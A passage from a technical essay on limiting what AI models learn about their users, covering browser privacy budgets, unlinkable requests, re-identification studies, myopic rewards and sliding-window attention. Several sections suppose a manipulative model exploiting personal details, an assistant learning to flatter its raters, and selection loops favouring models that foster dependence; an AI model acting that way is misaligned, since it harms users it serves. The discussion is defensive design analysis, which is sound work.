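In the 20-bit example, the result depends on which script runs first. If the advertising script runs before the page's own code, it can read the graphics card, using 3 bits of the budget, and the browser refuses to reveal the screen size instead. Scripts can load in a different order on each visit, depending on the network, so a page might fail for some visitors in a way the developer can't reproduce.

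If everything on a page shares one budget, an embedded advertisement can break the page. Separate budgets for the page and the advertiser would prevent this, but Snyder and Livshits showed in *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets* (2019) how a tracker could exploit them. It could register ten cheap domains, embed a frame from each in the page, collect a tenth of the fingerprint in each frame, and combine the parts.

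They found no good lifetime for a budget either. A budget that resets every day gives little protection, because the tracker can continue the next day. A longer lifetime makes it hard for developers to change their sites. For example, if the budget allows one feature every three days and a site replaces feature X with feature Y on Tuesday, the site breaks that day for anyone who visited on Monday.

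Rescorla expected many existing sites to exceed any plausible limit, but Gretenkort's thesis is evidence against this. Gretenkort visited 10,000 popular sites with a modified browser that logged which properties each site read, and concluded that the sites read many properties, but not so many that an entropy limit would be infeasible. The browser never refused a read, so Gretenkort couldn't observe what enforcing a limit would break. Gretenkort also thought Google had left important problems unsolved, including trackers that spread their fingerprinting over several websites.

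### The budget as an identifier

Snyder and Livshits also noticed that a tracker can use a spent budget to store a record and read it back later. Rescorla described how this could work. If a browser has 40 readable properties worth 1 bit each and a budget of 20 bits, a tracker can use up the budget on a user's first visit by reading 20 properties at random. On the next visit it tries all 40. The browser repeats the 20 answers it has already given and refuses the rest, so the tracker recovers its original selection.

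There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 properties out of 40, so the selection can carry about 37 bits. That is enough to single out one person on Earth, even if the properties have the same values in every browser. If the tracker's budget follows it from site to site, the pattern works like a cookie that the user can't see. Returning generic answers instead of errors doesn't fully hide the pattern, because any answer that differs from the generic one shows that the read succeeded.

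### What became of the proposal

According to Google's *Feedback Report*, the Privacy Budget was still under active discussion at the end of 2022 and would not be enforced before Chrome removed third-party cookies, which Google then planned for 2024. In its report for the first quarter of 2024, Google (2024) said it was no longer actively considering the idea. The explainer now opens with a note that the proposal is inactive. Google gave no reason in either place, so it is unclear how much the critics influenced the decision.

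The budget belonged to the Privacy Sandbox, Google's programme to replace third-party cookies with less intrusive technologies. Chrome ended up keeping those cookies, and Google abandoned most of the programme after abandoning the budget. On 17 October 2025, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire many of the programme's parts, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value. These included IP Protection, which was meant to hide users' IP addresses from trackers. Google kept a few parts, including tools for signing in and preventing fraud. Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* scheduled Topics, which tells advertisers about a user's interests, for deprecation in Chrome 144, due in January 2026, and removal in Chrome 150, due in July 2026. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, released Google from the commitments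 about the Sandbox that the regulator had accepted in 2022.

Rescorla had recommended reducing what browsers reveal instead of metering it. New web features should expose as little as possible, existing ones should gradually expose less, and browsers should block sites they catch fingerprinting. Such work continues, and in September 2025 the web standards body W3C published *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (Doty and Ritter, 2025), a guide for people who write those specifications.

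### From browsers to written requests

Assigning bits to text is harder than assigning them to browser properties. Chrome's engineers could list the properties that a website can read, but nobody can list everything a paragraph of English might reveal. To assign bits to "my boss is on maternity leave", a filter would have to recognise the remark as a fact about the writer and estimate how many users could have made it. Facts in text are also often correlated. Leeds and the engineer's beam size both imply Britain, so adding their bits together counts the country twice. Writing style comes with every message, much as the user-agent string comes with every browser request, so a filter has to treat it as information the model uses.

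Identifying bits also measure harm better for browsers than for AI systems. A tracker only needs to recognise someone, whereas a manipulative model could exploit the remark about maternity leave, which carries only a few identifying bits.

Disguising a browser or a message can make its user easier to identify. Eckersley noticed 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones but had the Flash player installed, which iPhones didn't support. If a filter changed Leeds to Houston but left the British beam size unchanged, the engineer's message would stand out in much the same way.

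The problem of order mostly disappears when an episode consists of a single request. A filter can estimate how much the whole message reveals about the user before the model reads any of it, and return it to the user for editing if it exceeds the budget. The problem comes back with agents, which open files and run searches as they work. An agent that uses up its budget on a long e-mail thread may be unable to open the drawing it needs, while another run of the same task opens the drawing first and succeeds. If several copies of a model work on one task, each with its own budget, they can also pool what they learn, like the tracker's ten frames.

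A budget can't be used to track users if it resets with every episode and nothing else carries over. But a user whose requests can be linked can reveal a full budget's worth of information in each episode. If the operator instead keeps a running total for each user, it has to store a record of that user, and the model can infer from a refusal early in an episode that the user has used the system before.

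Chrome also had to keep working with existing sites, whose developers had never planned for a budget, so it couldn't refuse a property just because nobody had assigned it a number of bits. The operator of a domain-restricted system can accept only inputs that have been assigned one, such as a form with a fixed list of fields, and can base each field's count on the number of values it allows. These counts need no statistics about users, and their sum is a valid upper limit even when the fields are correlated. For browsers, such counts would have been far too high. Rescorla mentions the version number in QUIC, a network protocol, which is 32 bits long but was the same in every browser and so revealed nothing. Counting all 32 bits would have used up the whole budget.

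Google's plan for browsers to send details only when sites request them would also suit a technical assistant. Software could withhold everything but the calculation and let the model request a particular item, such as the steel grade, when the task requires it. Only details the task uses would then count against the budget in bits, and the operator could see if a model checking a beam had started requesting details about the engineer.

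## One request per episode and a cap on its length

Software can count requests and tokens exactly, without estimating what each remark reveals about its writer. The strictest limit on requests allows one request and one answer per episode. A length cap then limits the size of the request and whatever the software adds to it.

### From blank state to deletion

A one-request episode starts with a context that holds only the operator's standing instructions, which are the same for every user. The software adds one request and checks its length. The model reads the request, reasons as needed and writes an answer. The software sends the answer to the user, then deletes the request, the reasoning, the answer and any intermediate results. These include the key-value cache, a store of the model's internal calculations that servers often keep for a while to avoid processing the same text twice.

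If the engineer in Leeds then asks "What if I restrain it at third points?", the question starts a new episode with no record of what "it" refers to, so the engineer has to describe the beam again.

In most chat products, the model doesn't remember the conversation. The software resends the whole transcript each time the user types something, so by the tenth question the context holds ten messages from the same person. A developer can impose the one-request rule by not resending the transcript. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* when they built a chat program around Apple's cloud model, because they wanted each answer to a test question to be independent of earlier ones.

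### What still crosses the boundary

A blank state achieves little if the software immediately fills it with facts from earlier episodes. Information about a user can cross the boundary in several ways, often without the user noticing:

- A memory feature may summarise each conversation when it ends and use the summary to update a description of the user, which the software adds to later contexts. Ken Liu and Erik Chi, who created the Open Anonymity Project, describe such a process in a podcast, Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*.
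- Users write custom instructions once, and the software repeats them with every request. "I'm a structural engineer in a two-person office, keep it short" reveals the same facts each time, and its exact wording shows that the requests share an author.
- The software may put the user's name, e-mail address, time zone or local time into the system prompt, the text that a model reads before the request.
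- A search of the user's files may return old e-mails, or notes that the user saved from an earlier answer.
- Users who miss the continuity of a chat may paste the previous question and answer into the new request.

The operator can switch off everything on this list except the pasting, which only a length cap or a filter can limit.

### Why requests should be unlinkable

An operator that deletes every context can still keep a log of requests under each user's name, which it could later turn into a profile or use for training. Unlinkable requests make such a profile much harder to build, even for an operator that breaks its own rules. Liu defines unlinkable inference as a service in which whoever runs the model cannot link a user's queries to each other or to the user's identity.

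A service can hide a user's identity and still leave their queries linkable. *LLM Tor*, a small open-source project, attaches long-lived anonymous tokens to every request so that its server can block abusive users. Nobody can trace the tokens to a name, but they show which requests came from the same person. This gives little protection against a manipulative model, which can exploit linked requests without a name. *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, is meant to hide both the user's identity and the links between requests. A user could deposit the equivalent of $100 and make 500 queries, and the provider would know that each was paid for but not that one person had sent them all.

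Several of these systems rely on blind signatures, which let a provider check that a request comes from a legitimate user without learning which one. The user's device picks a random number as its token and disguises it with a second random number. The provider checks the account and signs the disguised token. The device then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the provider has never seen. When the device later spends the token, the provider can verify the signature but can't match the token to an account.

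### What Apple, Google and Meta guarantee

Apple uses this technique in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the model on a phone or laptop. In the original announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised that the servers would use personal data only to fulfil the request and would keep none of it afterwards, even in logs.

Dittmar and colleagues describe how a device sends a request to Apple. The device first proves to an identity service that it is eligible and receives a long-lived, blind-signed token. It uses this token to get a batch of one-time tokens, and attaches one to each request. The request travels through another company's relay, which sees the device's network address but can't decrypt the content. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token, and a randomly selected server decrypts the request and answers it.

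Cryptography can hide who sent a request, but it can't make the server delete the request afterward. Apple therefore publishes the software its servers run so outsiders can inspect how it handles data. In 2026, Apple began running part of the service on Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the core requirements stay the same there, including stateless computation and a design that prevents attackers from targeting a particular user. It also says the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

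Dittmar and colleagues found no sign that earlier requests affected later answers when they tested the service between December 2025 and March 2026. A server that stored requests without using them would also have passed this test. They did find a potential way to link requests. Each one-time token has an extra number, called a salt, that can be used to identify the long-lived token it came from. Only the server that runs the model receives everything needed to make this connection. The model reads the prompt, not the tokens, so the weakness would matter here only if other software linked the requests and passed the result to the model. The "one-time" tokens also worked two to five times. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol.

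Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, has similar parts. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists relays run by other companies and anonymous tokens that separate the user's login from the model. InfoQ (2025) quotes Google's promise to keep inputs only as long as the query requires. In Google's announcement, *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) said that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google".

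NCC Group, a security firm Google hired to review the system, reached a narrower conclusion. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report that the servers hold user data only in working memory, for as short a time as possible, and that the design protects well against a rogue employee. But Google as an organisation could still extract the data, because it builds the chips and controls the system that authorises the servers. The reviewers considered this unavoidable with present technology. They also found that the timing of traffic through the relay might reveal users' identities under certain conditions. Google replied that it is difficult to match traffic to individual users because so many people use the system at once.

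Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the company's version for WhatsApp, which uses anonymous credentials and routing through a third party. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reported a new feature that runs on this technology and saves no conversations. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* adds that the user's account keeps no record once a session ends. Outsiders are supposed to be able to verify the system through public logs. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, a security firm examined 40 sections of these logs in May 2026 and found 30 still in their initial state and 10 not set up. This casts doubt on the verification but doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's messages.

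Incognito Chat holds whole conversations, so it limits what remains after a session more than what the model can learn during one. Other private modes may do less. Chi, who makes a competing product with Liu, says that ChatGPT's private mode hides a conversation from the user's history but leaves it tied to the account.

None of these systems changes what the model reads in the prompt, either. Liu gives the example of someone who asks where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto. Many people could have sent that question, so removing the account details protects the sender well. It does much less for someone who uploads a CV and then has an hour-long therapy session with the model.

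### What separation saves

Evidence about a writer accumulates across texts. Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, measured this with Reddit comments. They took up to 16 comments from each of 100 people and had a program compare them with other comments from a pool of about 68,000 people that included those 100. The program converts writing into lists of numbers that are similar when the author is the same. It placed the right person among its top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with 16.

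Eight random guesses would include the right author about once in 8,500 tries. One comment made success about 170 times as likely, so it leaked 7.4 bits to an observer with eight guesses. Sixteen comments leaked 12.9 bits. That is less than twice as much, but the success rate rose more than fortyfold because about 13 bits are enough to put the right author in the top eight nearly every time. The 2% success rate for one comment is a rough figure, since it represents only two people out of 100. Bao and Carpuat also seem to have kept the comparison samples as short as the texts under test, and an observer with longer samples might do better from a single comment.

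A similar pattern appears when the attack uses what people say instead of how they write. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films during 2024 in both a large general forum and at least one of five smaller ones. A language model reduced each person's posts to film titles, estimated ratings and dates. The attack then tried to match each user's activity in the general forum to their activity in the smaller ones. The table shows how many users it matched correctly when 90% of its answers were right.

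| Films discussed in both places | Users | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Users chose how many films to discuss, so other differences between them may explain some of the increase. For example, users with ten films in common probably post more and write longer reviews. The last group is also small, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 54%. But even with one shared film, a correct match was about 300 times as likely as it would be by random guessing.

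If the engineer asks sixteen questions in one chat, the model can combine the clues in all of them. Sending each question as a separate, unlinkable request limits each run of the model to the clues in that question. This helps less if the content of the questions links them. Three questions in one afternoon about the same steel section over the same 9.2-metre span clearly belong to one job, whatever tokens are sent with them.

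Separating requests also makes other protections more effective. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) point out in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* that rewriting each text to hide its author may not be enough if someone later reads the rewritten texts together, because they can still share habits of style. Their method chooses the rewrites jointly to make the collection as a whole harder to link, which requires the software to hold the whole collection. In a one-request design, the model's side keeps nothing, so the software would have to run on the user's own device.

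### Where to count the tokens

A counter in the text box measures only what the user types, not the memory file, the account details or the attached drawing. The software should count tokens after it has assembled the entire context, and it should use the same tokenizer as the model because beam sizes and computer code take more tokens per character than ordinary prose. In a system like Apple's, the gateway receives only encrypted text, so the check has to run on the user's device or on the server that decrypts the request.

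A single limit on the whole context is a poor choice because some parts can reveal more about the user than others. A structural design tool might need 5,000 tokens from a published building code. If the software selects that text using only the request, it reveals nothing about the user beyond what the request already does. But under a total limit of 6,000 tokens, a user whose question doesn't need the building code can fill the whole allowance with e-mails.

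An operator could instead allow 150 tokens for the request, 500 for the user's own files and 5,000 for published documents. Tool results, such as those from a search of the firm's project database, need their own limit. It should apply to the combined results in an episode, because an agent can evade a limit on each result by making many small searches.

### Which end to cut

The simplest way to handle a request that is too long is to cut it off at the limit, but this can remove what the model needs. The first 22 words of the engineer's message are about the engineer, the office and the absent boss, and the beam comes only after that. If the software keeps the first 30 words, it cuts the message in the middle of "primary school", before any dimensions. The model then receives the information that nobody else in the office will check the work, but no description of the work itself.

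Keeping only the last 30 words is better, but still not good. It removes the mentions of the absent boss and the city, but it also cuts "457", the first number in the beam's designation. It leaves in the deadline and the remark about being nervous.

The software could instead reject the message and ask the engineer to shorten it. This takes the engineer more time, but they know which words the calculation needs. It also avoids a dangerous failure in which the software silently removes a load or a restraint and the model confidently answers a different problem.

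### Why half the length isn't half the leak

People often introduce themselves before they get to the details, so personal information isn't spread evenly through a text. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model write 822 interviews about using AI at work, based on public information about real people. Each interview has eight answers. The first averages 129.9 words and the others 96.8, so the first answer makes up about 16% of what the interviewee says, but it contains 47.7% of the personal attributes that appear anywhere in the interview.

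Suppose a cap keeps only the first four answers, which contain 52% of the words. If the remaining attributes are spread evenly over the other seven answers, the cap keeps about 70% of all the attributes. Keeping only the last four answers, which contain almost the same amount of text, would leave about 30%.

These exact proportions probably don't apply to technical requests. The interviews are synthetic, and their opening answers are meant to establish the speaker's profession, whereas a request may begin with the problem. People did no better than chance when Wen and Li asked them to tell the synthetic interviews from real ones, but that test concerned how natural the interviews seemed, not where personal details appear in them.

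Leakage also doesn't shrink in proportion to length because a message can reveal the same fact more than once. A cap that removes Leeds from the engineer's message still leaves the British beam size, which also points to Britain. The film and comment experiments show that cutting evidence can greatly reduce identification when there was barely enough to identify someone, but makes little difference when there was much more than enough.

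### Users who write more densely

Users can also respond to a cap by fitting more into fewer words. The engineer might send this instead:

> 457x191x82 UB S355, 9.2m, midspan restraint. Mb 370kNm ok? On my own this wk, due Fri.

This message is about a quarter of the original length. The cap removed the apology and many identifying details, including the city, the school and the maternity leave. But the message still says that the engineer is working alone against a deadline.

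The ceiling of 16.6 bits per token still applies to an abbreviated message, but estimates based on ordinary English do not, because abbreviated text is less predictable. A developer who set the cap by assuming one bit per character would underestimate what 150 tokens of shorthand can carry. The user's choice of abbreviations may also be distinctive.

Some users will split one long question into several short ones, so the cap limits what the system learns only if nothing links the requests. Others will move text into an attached file if files have a higher limit. A cap works better when the interface explains what to leave out, because with only a word limit, the engineer has no reason to cut the personal detail "on my own this wk" before the technical detail "midspan restraint".

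### Reward that ends with the episode

Developers can also apply the one-request rule during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out behaviour and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. Suppose an assistant could ask the engineer a few personal questions now, making its present answer somewhat worse, and use the replies to win approval next week. If the reward depends only on the present answer, and next week's episode starts from a blank state, the questions reduce the reward without any later benefit, so training should discourage them.

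Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) built a theoretical design on this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. In their "boxed myopic" system, a human operator sits in a sealed room with a computer, gives the system tasks and awards it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. Anything the system causes outside could affect the room only after the episode's last reward, so influence over the outside world can't increase the reward it gets in that episode. Cohen et al. proved that, under certain assumptions, such a system would eventually stop seeking that influence. One assumption is that predicting rewards by simulating the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone.

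The proof doesn't cover the operator, because it applies only to the world outside the room. A system rewarded for pleasing the operator can still benefit from learning what pleases that person, as long as the benefit comes before the door opens. So can a one-request assistant whose reward depends on the user's rating. A deferential engineer may rate a reassuring answer above a correct one that creates more work. Basing the reward on an independent calculation of the beam's strength would remove much of the incentive to learn what pleases the user.

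The boxed system also learns from all its past episodes, so limiting its reward to one episode doesn't limit its knowledge to that episode. A developer who wants both limits has to separately make each episode start from a blank state.

Developers may also reward long-term effects without meaning to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their test, a learner repeatedly chooses between an action that gives more reward now and one that gives less now but increases the next reward. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always choose the first action. But when the researchers added an outer loop that compared several learners and replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, learners could come to favour the second. The loop selected for success over many steps, even though each learner's own training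 counted only the immediate reward.

Their remedy was to rotate the learners among different environments, so that another learner benefited from any investment. Unlinkable requests don't achieve this by themselves. If a company trains one model for everyone, that model benefits from its earlier influence on a user even when nobody can tell that the user has returned.

AI companies also have outer loops. A team may train two versions of an assistant on single answers, then release the one that brings more users back after a month. If one version makes people dependent on it, the comparison favours that version, even though no reward in training spanned two requests. To avoid this, the team would have to choose between versions on single answers too. Even then, the model might have other tendencies from its original training on human text, which contains many examples of people getting to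 know someone in order to get a favour later.

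## Sliding windows and fixed-size memory

A conversation can continue under a length cap if old text drops out as new text arrives. Engineers call this a sliding window, but they use the name for two designs, and only one confines the model to the text in the window.

Truncation uses ordinary software to delete the oldest part of the transcript before each turn. The model then starts from a blank state and reads the rest. If the limit is 2,000 tokens, the answer can depend only on those 2,000 tokens.

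Sliding-window attention builds the limit into the model. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers, and attention updates that state with information from earlier tokens' states. Sliding-window attention lets each token draw on only the last W positions, including its own. As the window moves, the model keeps its calculations for recent tokens in its key-value cache and discards the oldest, rather than rereading the text. However, it made the calculations it keeps while older text was still in the window.

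### How old text gets past the window

Suppose the window size W is 100 tokens, and the first token of a conversation reveals that the user is a nurse. At the first layer, token 100 can take in information from token 1. At the second layer, token 199 can attend to token 100, whose state may now reflect the user's profession, even though token 1 is outside token 199's window. Each layer extends the reach by W − 1 tokens, so with L layers information can travel up to L × (W − 1) tokens.

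In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) presented this as an advantage of their model, one of the first popular open models to use the technique. The model has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, so its theoretical reach is about 131,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models use this path. They gave five open models a text that stated a secret code, followed by filler about trees, roads and weather, and then asked for the code. In one condition, the model kept its stored calculations for the last 512 tokens. In the other, it read those tokens afresh, as it would after truncation. They scored each answer against three wrong candidates, so a guess would be right 25% of the time.

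Once the code had left the window, the models that reread the text from scratch did no better than guessing, while those that kept their calculations could often still produce it. At the first position where they could no longer access the code directly, Meta's Muse Glimmer was correct 100% of the time, Mistral 7B 97% and Llama 3.1 8B 82%. Two small Qwen models were correct 32% and 47% of the time.

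A harder version included an announcement early in the text that the code would follow a certain marker, and put the marker and code much later. When the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the window and the announcement was at least 512 tokens before the code, Muse Glimmer still averaged 62.9% and Mistral 7B 39.9%. The other three models were close to chance.

With four candidates, these tests can demonstrate a leak of at most 2 bits, but one bit is enough to record whether anyone will check the user's work. In some tests, the code was still in the window but the sentence identifying it as the secret had gone. Models that kept their calculations could usually still pick out the code, because they had processed it while that sentence was in view. In the same way, the stored state of an ordinary word such as "we" could reflect an earlier remark about who "we" are.

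A developer can check for this leak by running the model twice with the same text in the window but different text before it. If truncation works, the model's probabilities for the next token should be the same both times, apart from rounding errors. If they differ by more, information from the earlier text has carried over. The check would also catch software that deletes old text but saves time by reusing the cached calculations for the remaining text.

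In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that keeping the cache generated each new token up to 22.2 times faster than rebuilding the window from text. A chat program that truncates only between turns needs to rebuild the window just once per turn, so the stricter limit slows it much less.

### Layers that see everything

Many newer models don't even have the L × (W − 1) limit, because some of their layers attend to the whole context. A single such layer lets the latest token attend directly to the first.

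Google's Gemma 3 (2025) alternates sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, according to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025) also mix the two. A survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), lists Gemma 4 with four or five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer, and Step-3.7-Flash with three. Muse Glimmer also has three for each full-attention layer, each with a window of 2,048 tokens. DeLise and Cromelin had to cut the cache of its full-attention layers to 512 tokens for their test, because in normal use the model could have looked the code up directly.

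Other current models don't use a sliding window. The survey lists Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, as using full attention throughout. A developer therefore can't infer that a model loses earlier information just because its description mentions a "sliding window".

Even when every layer has a window, the software may keep the old calculations in memory. The reference page *sliding window attention*, on the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's website, notes that a program can stop a layer from using them without deleting them. They then don't affect the model's answers, but they are still on the server.

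### How far information gets in practice

Theoretical reach measures how far information could travel, not how much of it survives. In August 2025 Guangxuan Xiao, the lead author of the 2023 paper, argued in a published analysis that the useful distance is far shorter. According to MIT HAN Lab's summary, *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the useful distance is proportional to the window size, regardless of the number of layers.

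The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) goes through the derivation, first assuming that each layer simply averages the states in its window of size W. Repeated averaging blurs information as it travels, so the useful distance grows with the square root of the number of layers L and is about 0.58 × W × √L. For Mistral 7B that would be about 13,400 tokens, a tenth of the theoretical reach.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's own state forward from layer to layer while attention adds a relatively small contribution. If the token's own state has weight α, information from other tokens has weight 1 − α, and its influence is multiplied by that factor each time it crosses a window of W tokens. From d tokens away, the influence is at most about (1 − α)^(d/W). With α at 0.95, 5% remains after one window, 0.25% after two and 0.0125% after three. The influence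 falls below 1% at about 1.5 windows, or at 2 windows if α is 0.9. For Mistral 7B, that means 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, and adding layers doesn't extend this range.

In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for a short range. They gave a model a window of 2,048 tokens, had it write long chains of reasoning, and then recalculated the probabilities of the last 2,048 tokens from only part of the text. When they used just those tokens, the probabilities were clearly off. Adding one more window of earlier text removed much of the error, and using more than four windows in total made little further difference.

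These results describe average influence, but a trained model can put most of its attention on one informative token and pass its information on. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on finding single facts hidden in texts of about 4,000 tokens, using a window of 128 tokens, or about 3% of each text. The model found the fact 9 to 17% of the time, depending on the task. If the facts were spread evenly through the texts, it was recovering them from roughly three to five windows back.

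Other tests show a sharp cut-off. When Xiao and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model a cache of 2,048 tokens and asked about lines it had read earlier, it was right 75.3% of the time at a distance of 1,840 tokens and never at 2,300. That task required the model to remember every line in case a question came up, whereas DeLise and Cromelin told their model in advance that the code mattered. A user's profession may be more like the code, because it is relevant to many later answers. Xiao's estimate is a reasonable guide to how quickly most old text fades, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to ensure that a particular fact is gone.

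### The tokens that never leave

Simple sliding windows can also make a model's predictions much worse once the earliest tokens are dropped, so engineers deliberately keep some of the old text. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama 2 13B on a book with a cache of only the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it was choosing between for each token, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens permanently, along with the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40.

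This happens because attention weights must add up to 1. Even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant to a token, its attention has to go somewhere, and models learn to put it on the first few tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks. Their content hardly matters, since replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60.

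Attention sinks need not reveal anything about the user. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the stored states of the first four can't contain anything that came after them. If every context opens with the same standing instructions, the sinks are identical for all users. If it opens with the user's message, the model may keep the user's first few words, such as "Morning, sorry to", for the whole conversation. Developers can avoid this by starting with line breaks or by building the sink into the model. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, gpt-oss has a learned number in each attention head that serves the same purpose without using a token.

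The greater risk is that developers will keep much more than four tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues permanently keep the whole prompt because the model otherwise loses the problem it is solving. Xiao and colleagues found that keeping 1,750 opening tokens instead of four improved scores on all six long-document tasks they tried. In a chat, though, a developer who keeps the first message to preserve the task may also keep the user's name and job until the end.

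### What the model's own answers carry

Truncation avoids all leaks through stored calculations, but the remaining text includes earlier answers that the model wrote when the deleted text was still in its context.

A statistics tutor's software might keep only the standing instructions, the model's latest answer and the user's new question. In the first turn, a user mentions being a nurse and asks what a 95% confidence interval is. The model explains it using the blood pressure of 80 patients on a ward.

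In the second turn, the user asks what happens with a smaller sample. The software has deleted the message about being a nurse but kept the answer about the ward. The model continues the example and replies that with 20 patients the interval would be about twice as wide. In the third turn, the user asks why. The model, which now sees only its second answer, explains that the width depends on the square root of the number of patients. In the fourth turn, the user asks for an exercise, and the model sets one about pain scores in a hospital.

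The user mentioned work only once, and the software deleted that message before the second turn. Two turns later, the model was still writing for someone in healthcare.

The evidence does get weaker. Statistics textbooks also use patients as examples, so the model in the fourth turn can't be sure why its earlier answer used them. Suppose one user in twenty works in healthcare, and the model chooses hospital examples for 90% of those users and 20% of everyone else. A hospital example in the window then raises the probability that this user works in healthcare from 5% to 19%. The phrase "on your ward" would have made it nearly certain. By the data-processing inequality, later answers can't add to what the first message revealed unless the user reveals more, but each answer can pass on all of that information.

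The same mechanism makes truncation workable for long tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues give the example of ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5. Once a model has added 42 and 84, it can discard both numbers as long as it keeps 126. In one method they tested, the software lets the model write up to a limit, deletes everything except the prompt and the last 256 tokens, and has the model continue. Those 256 tokens can contain a conclusion about the user just as easily as a sum. Some products go further and replace old text with a deliberate summary.

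An operator could filter both the user's requests and the model's answers before they return to the context. This is better than deleting the answers and keeping only the user's recent messages, because a question such as "Why twice?" would make no sense without the answer it refers to. In the tutor's case, the filter would have to replace the patients with something neutral, such as light bulbs, after the first turn.

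### Memory of a fixed size

Recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size state instead of a list of past tokens, and update it with each token they read. Any information they retain from earlier text has to be in that state. A state of n bits can hold at most n bits of information about the user, however long the conversation.

Linear attention is a simple example. Each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer, turns a token into a key k and a value v, which are lists of numbers. It then updates two running totals:

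s_t = s_{t−1} + φ(k_t)ᵀ v_t and z_t = z_{t−1} + φ(k_t)ᵀ

Here φ is a fixed or learned transformation of the key. The table records which values went with which keys, and z tracks the total weight so that the model can take an average. Both stay the same size as the text gets longer.

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues measured the speed and memory use of a small test model with 4 layers, each with 16 heads of dimension 64, at 16 bits per number. If φ leaves the dimension at 64, then s has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and z has 64, or 4,160 per head in total. The state across all 64 heads has 266,240 numbers, or about 4.26 million bits.

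That is a true upper limit, but it is about 129,000 times the 33 bits needed to single out one person on Earth. Two of the state's 266,240 numbers would almost be enough to do that. At 16.6 bits per token, the state has room for more than 250,000 tokens of arbitrary text, so in most conversations the text itself is a tighter limit than the size of the state.

The same calculation gives very different capacities for the two kinds of sliding window. Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000, so 4,096 tokens of text can carry at most about 61,300 bits. For each of those tokens, the model's cache holds a key and a value of 128 numbers each for 8 heads in each of 32 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is about a million bits per token.

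| What the model keeps | Most it can hold | Multiple of 33 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Text of Mistral 7B's window | 61,300 bits | 1,900 |
| State of the small linear-attention model | 4.26 million bits | 129,000 |
| Mistral 7B's cache for one window | 4.29 billion bits | 130 million |

The cache can hold about 2,000 copies of all the text within the model's theoretical reach, so its size does not usefully limit what the model can remember.

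In practice, models with a fixed-size state retain far less than the maximum. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that existing models converted to linear attention, even with a small sliding window added, were usually worse at finding hidden facts than the same models with a sliding window alone. But those conversions used little compute, and a model may fail to retrieve a fact that its state still holds. Developers also have a reason to enlarge the state, because *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model needs a larger state to handle longer texts well.

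Combining a fixed-size state with other kinds of layers can remove the limit on a model's memory. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 models, in which every fourth layer uses full attention and the rest are recurrent. The full-attention layers' cache grows with the text, so the model's total memory has no fixed limit.

*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) reports that models combining recurrent layers with sliding windows retrieved information from long texts better when their windows were shorter. With less recent text to look at directly, the models learned during training to make better use of their recurrent state. A developer who shortened the window and retrained such a model so that it would forget its users could therefore make it remember more about them.

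### Bits held and bits already used

Sliding windows and fixed-size states limit what a model holds at any one moment, but not how much information about the user has influenced the conversation by the time it ends.

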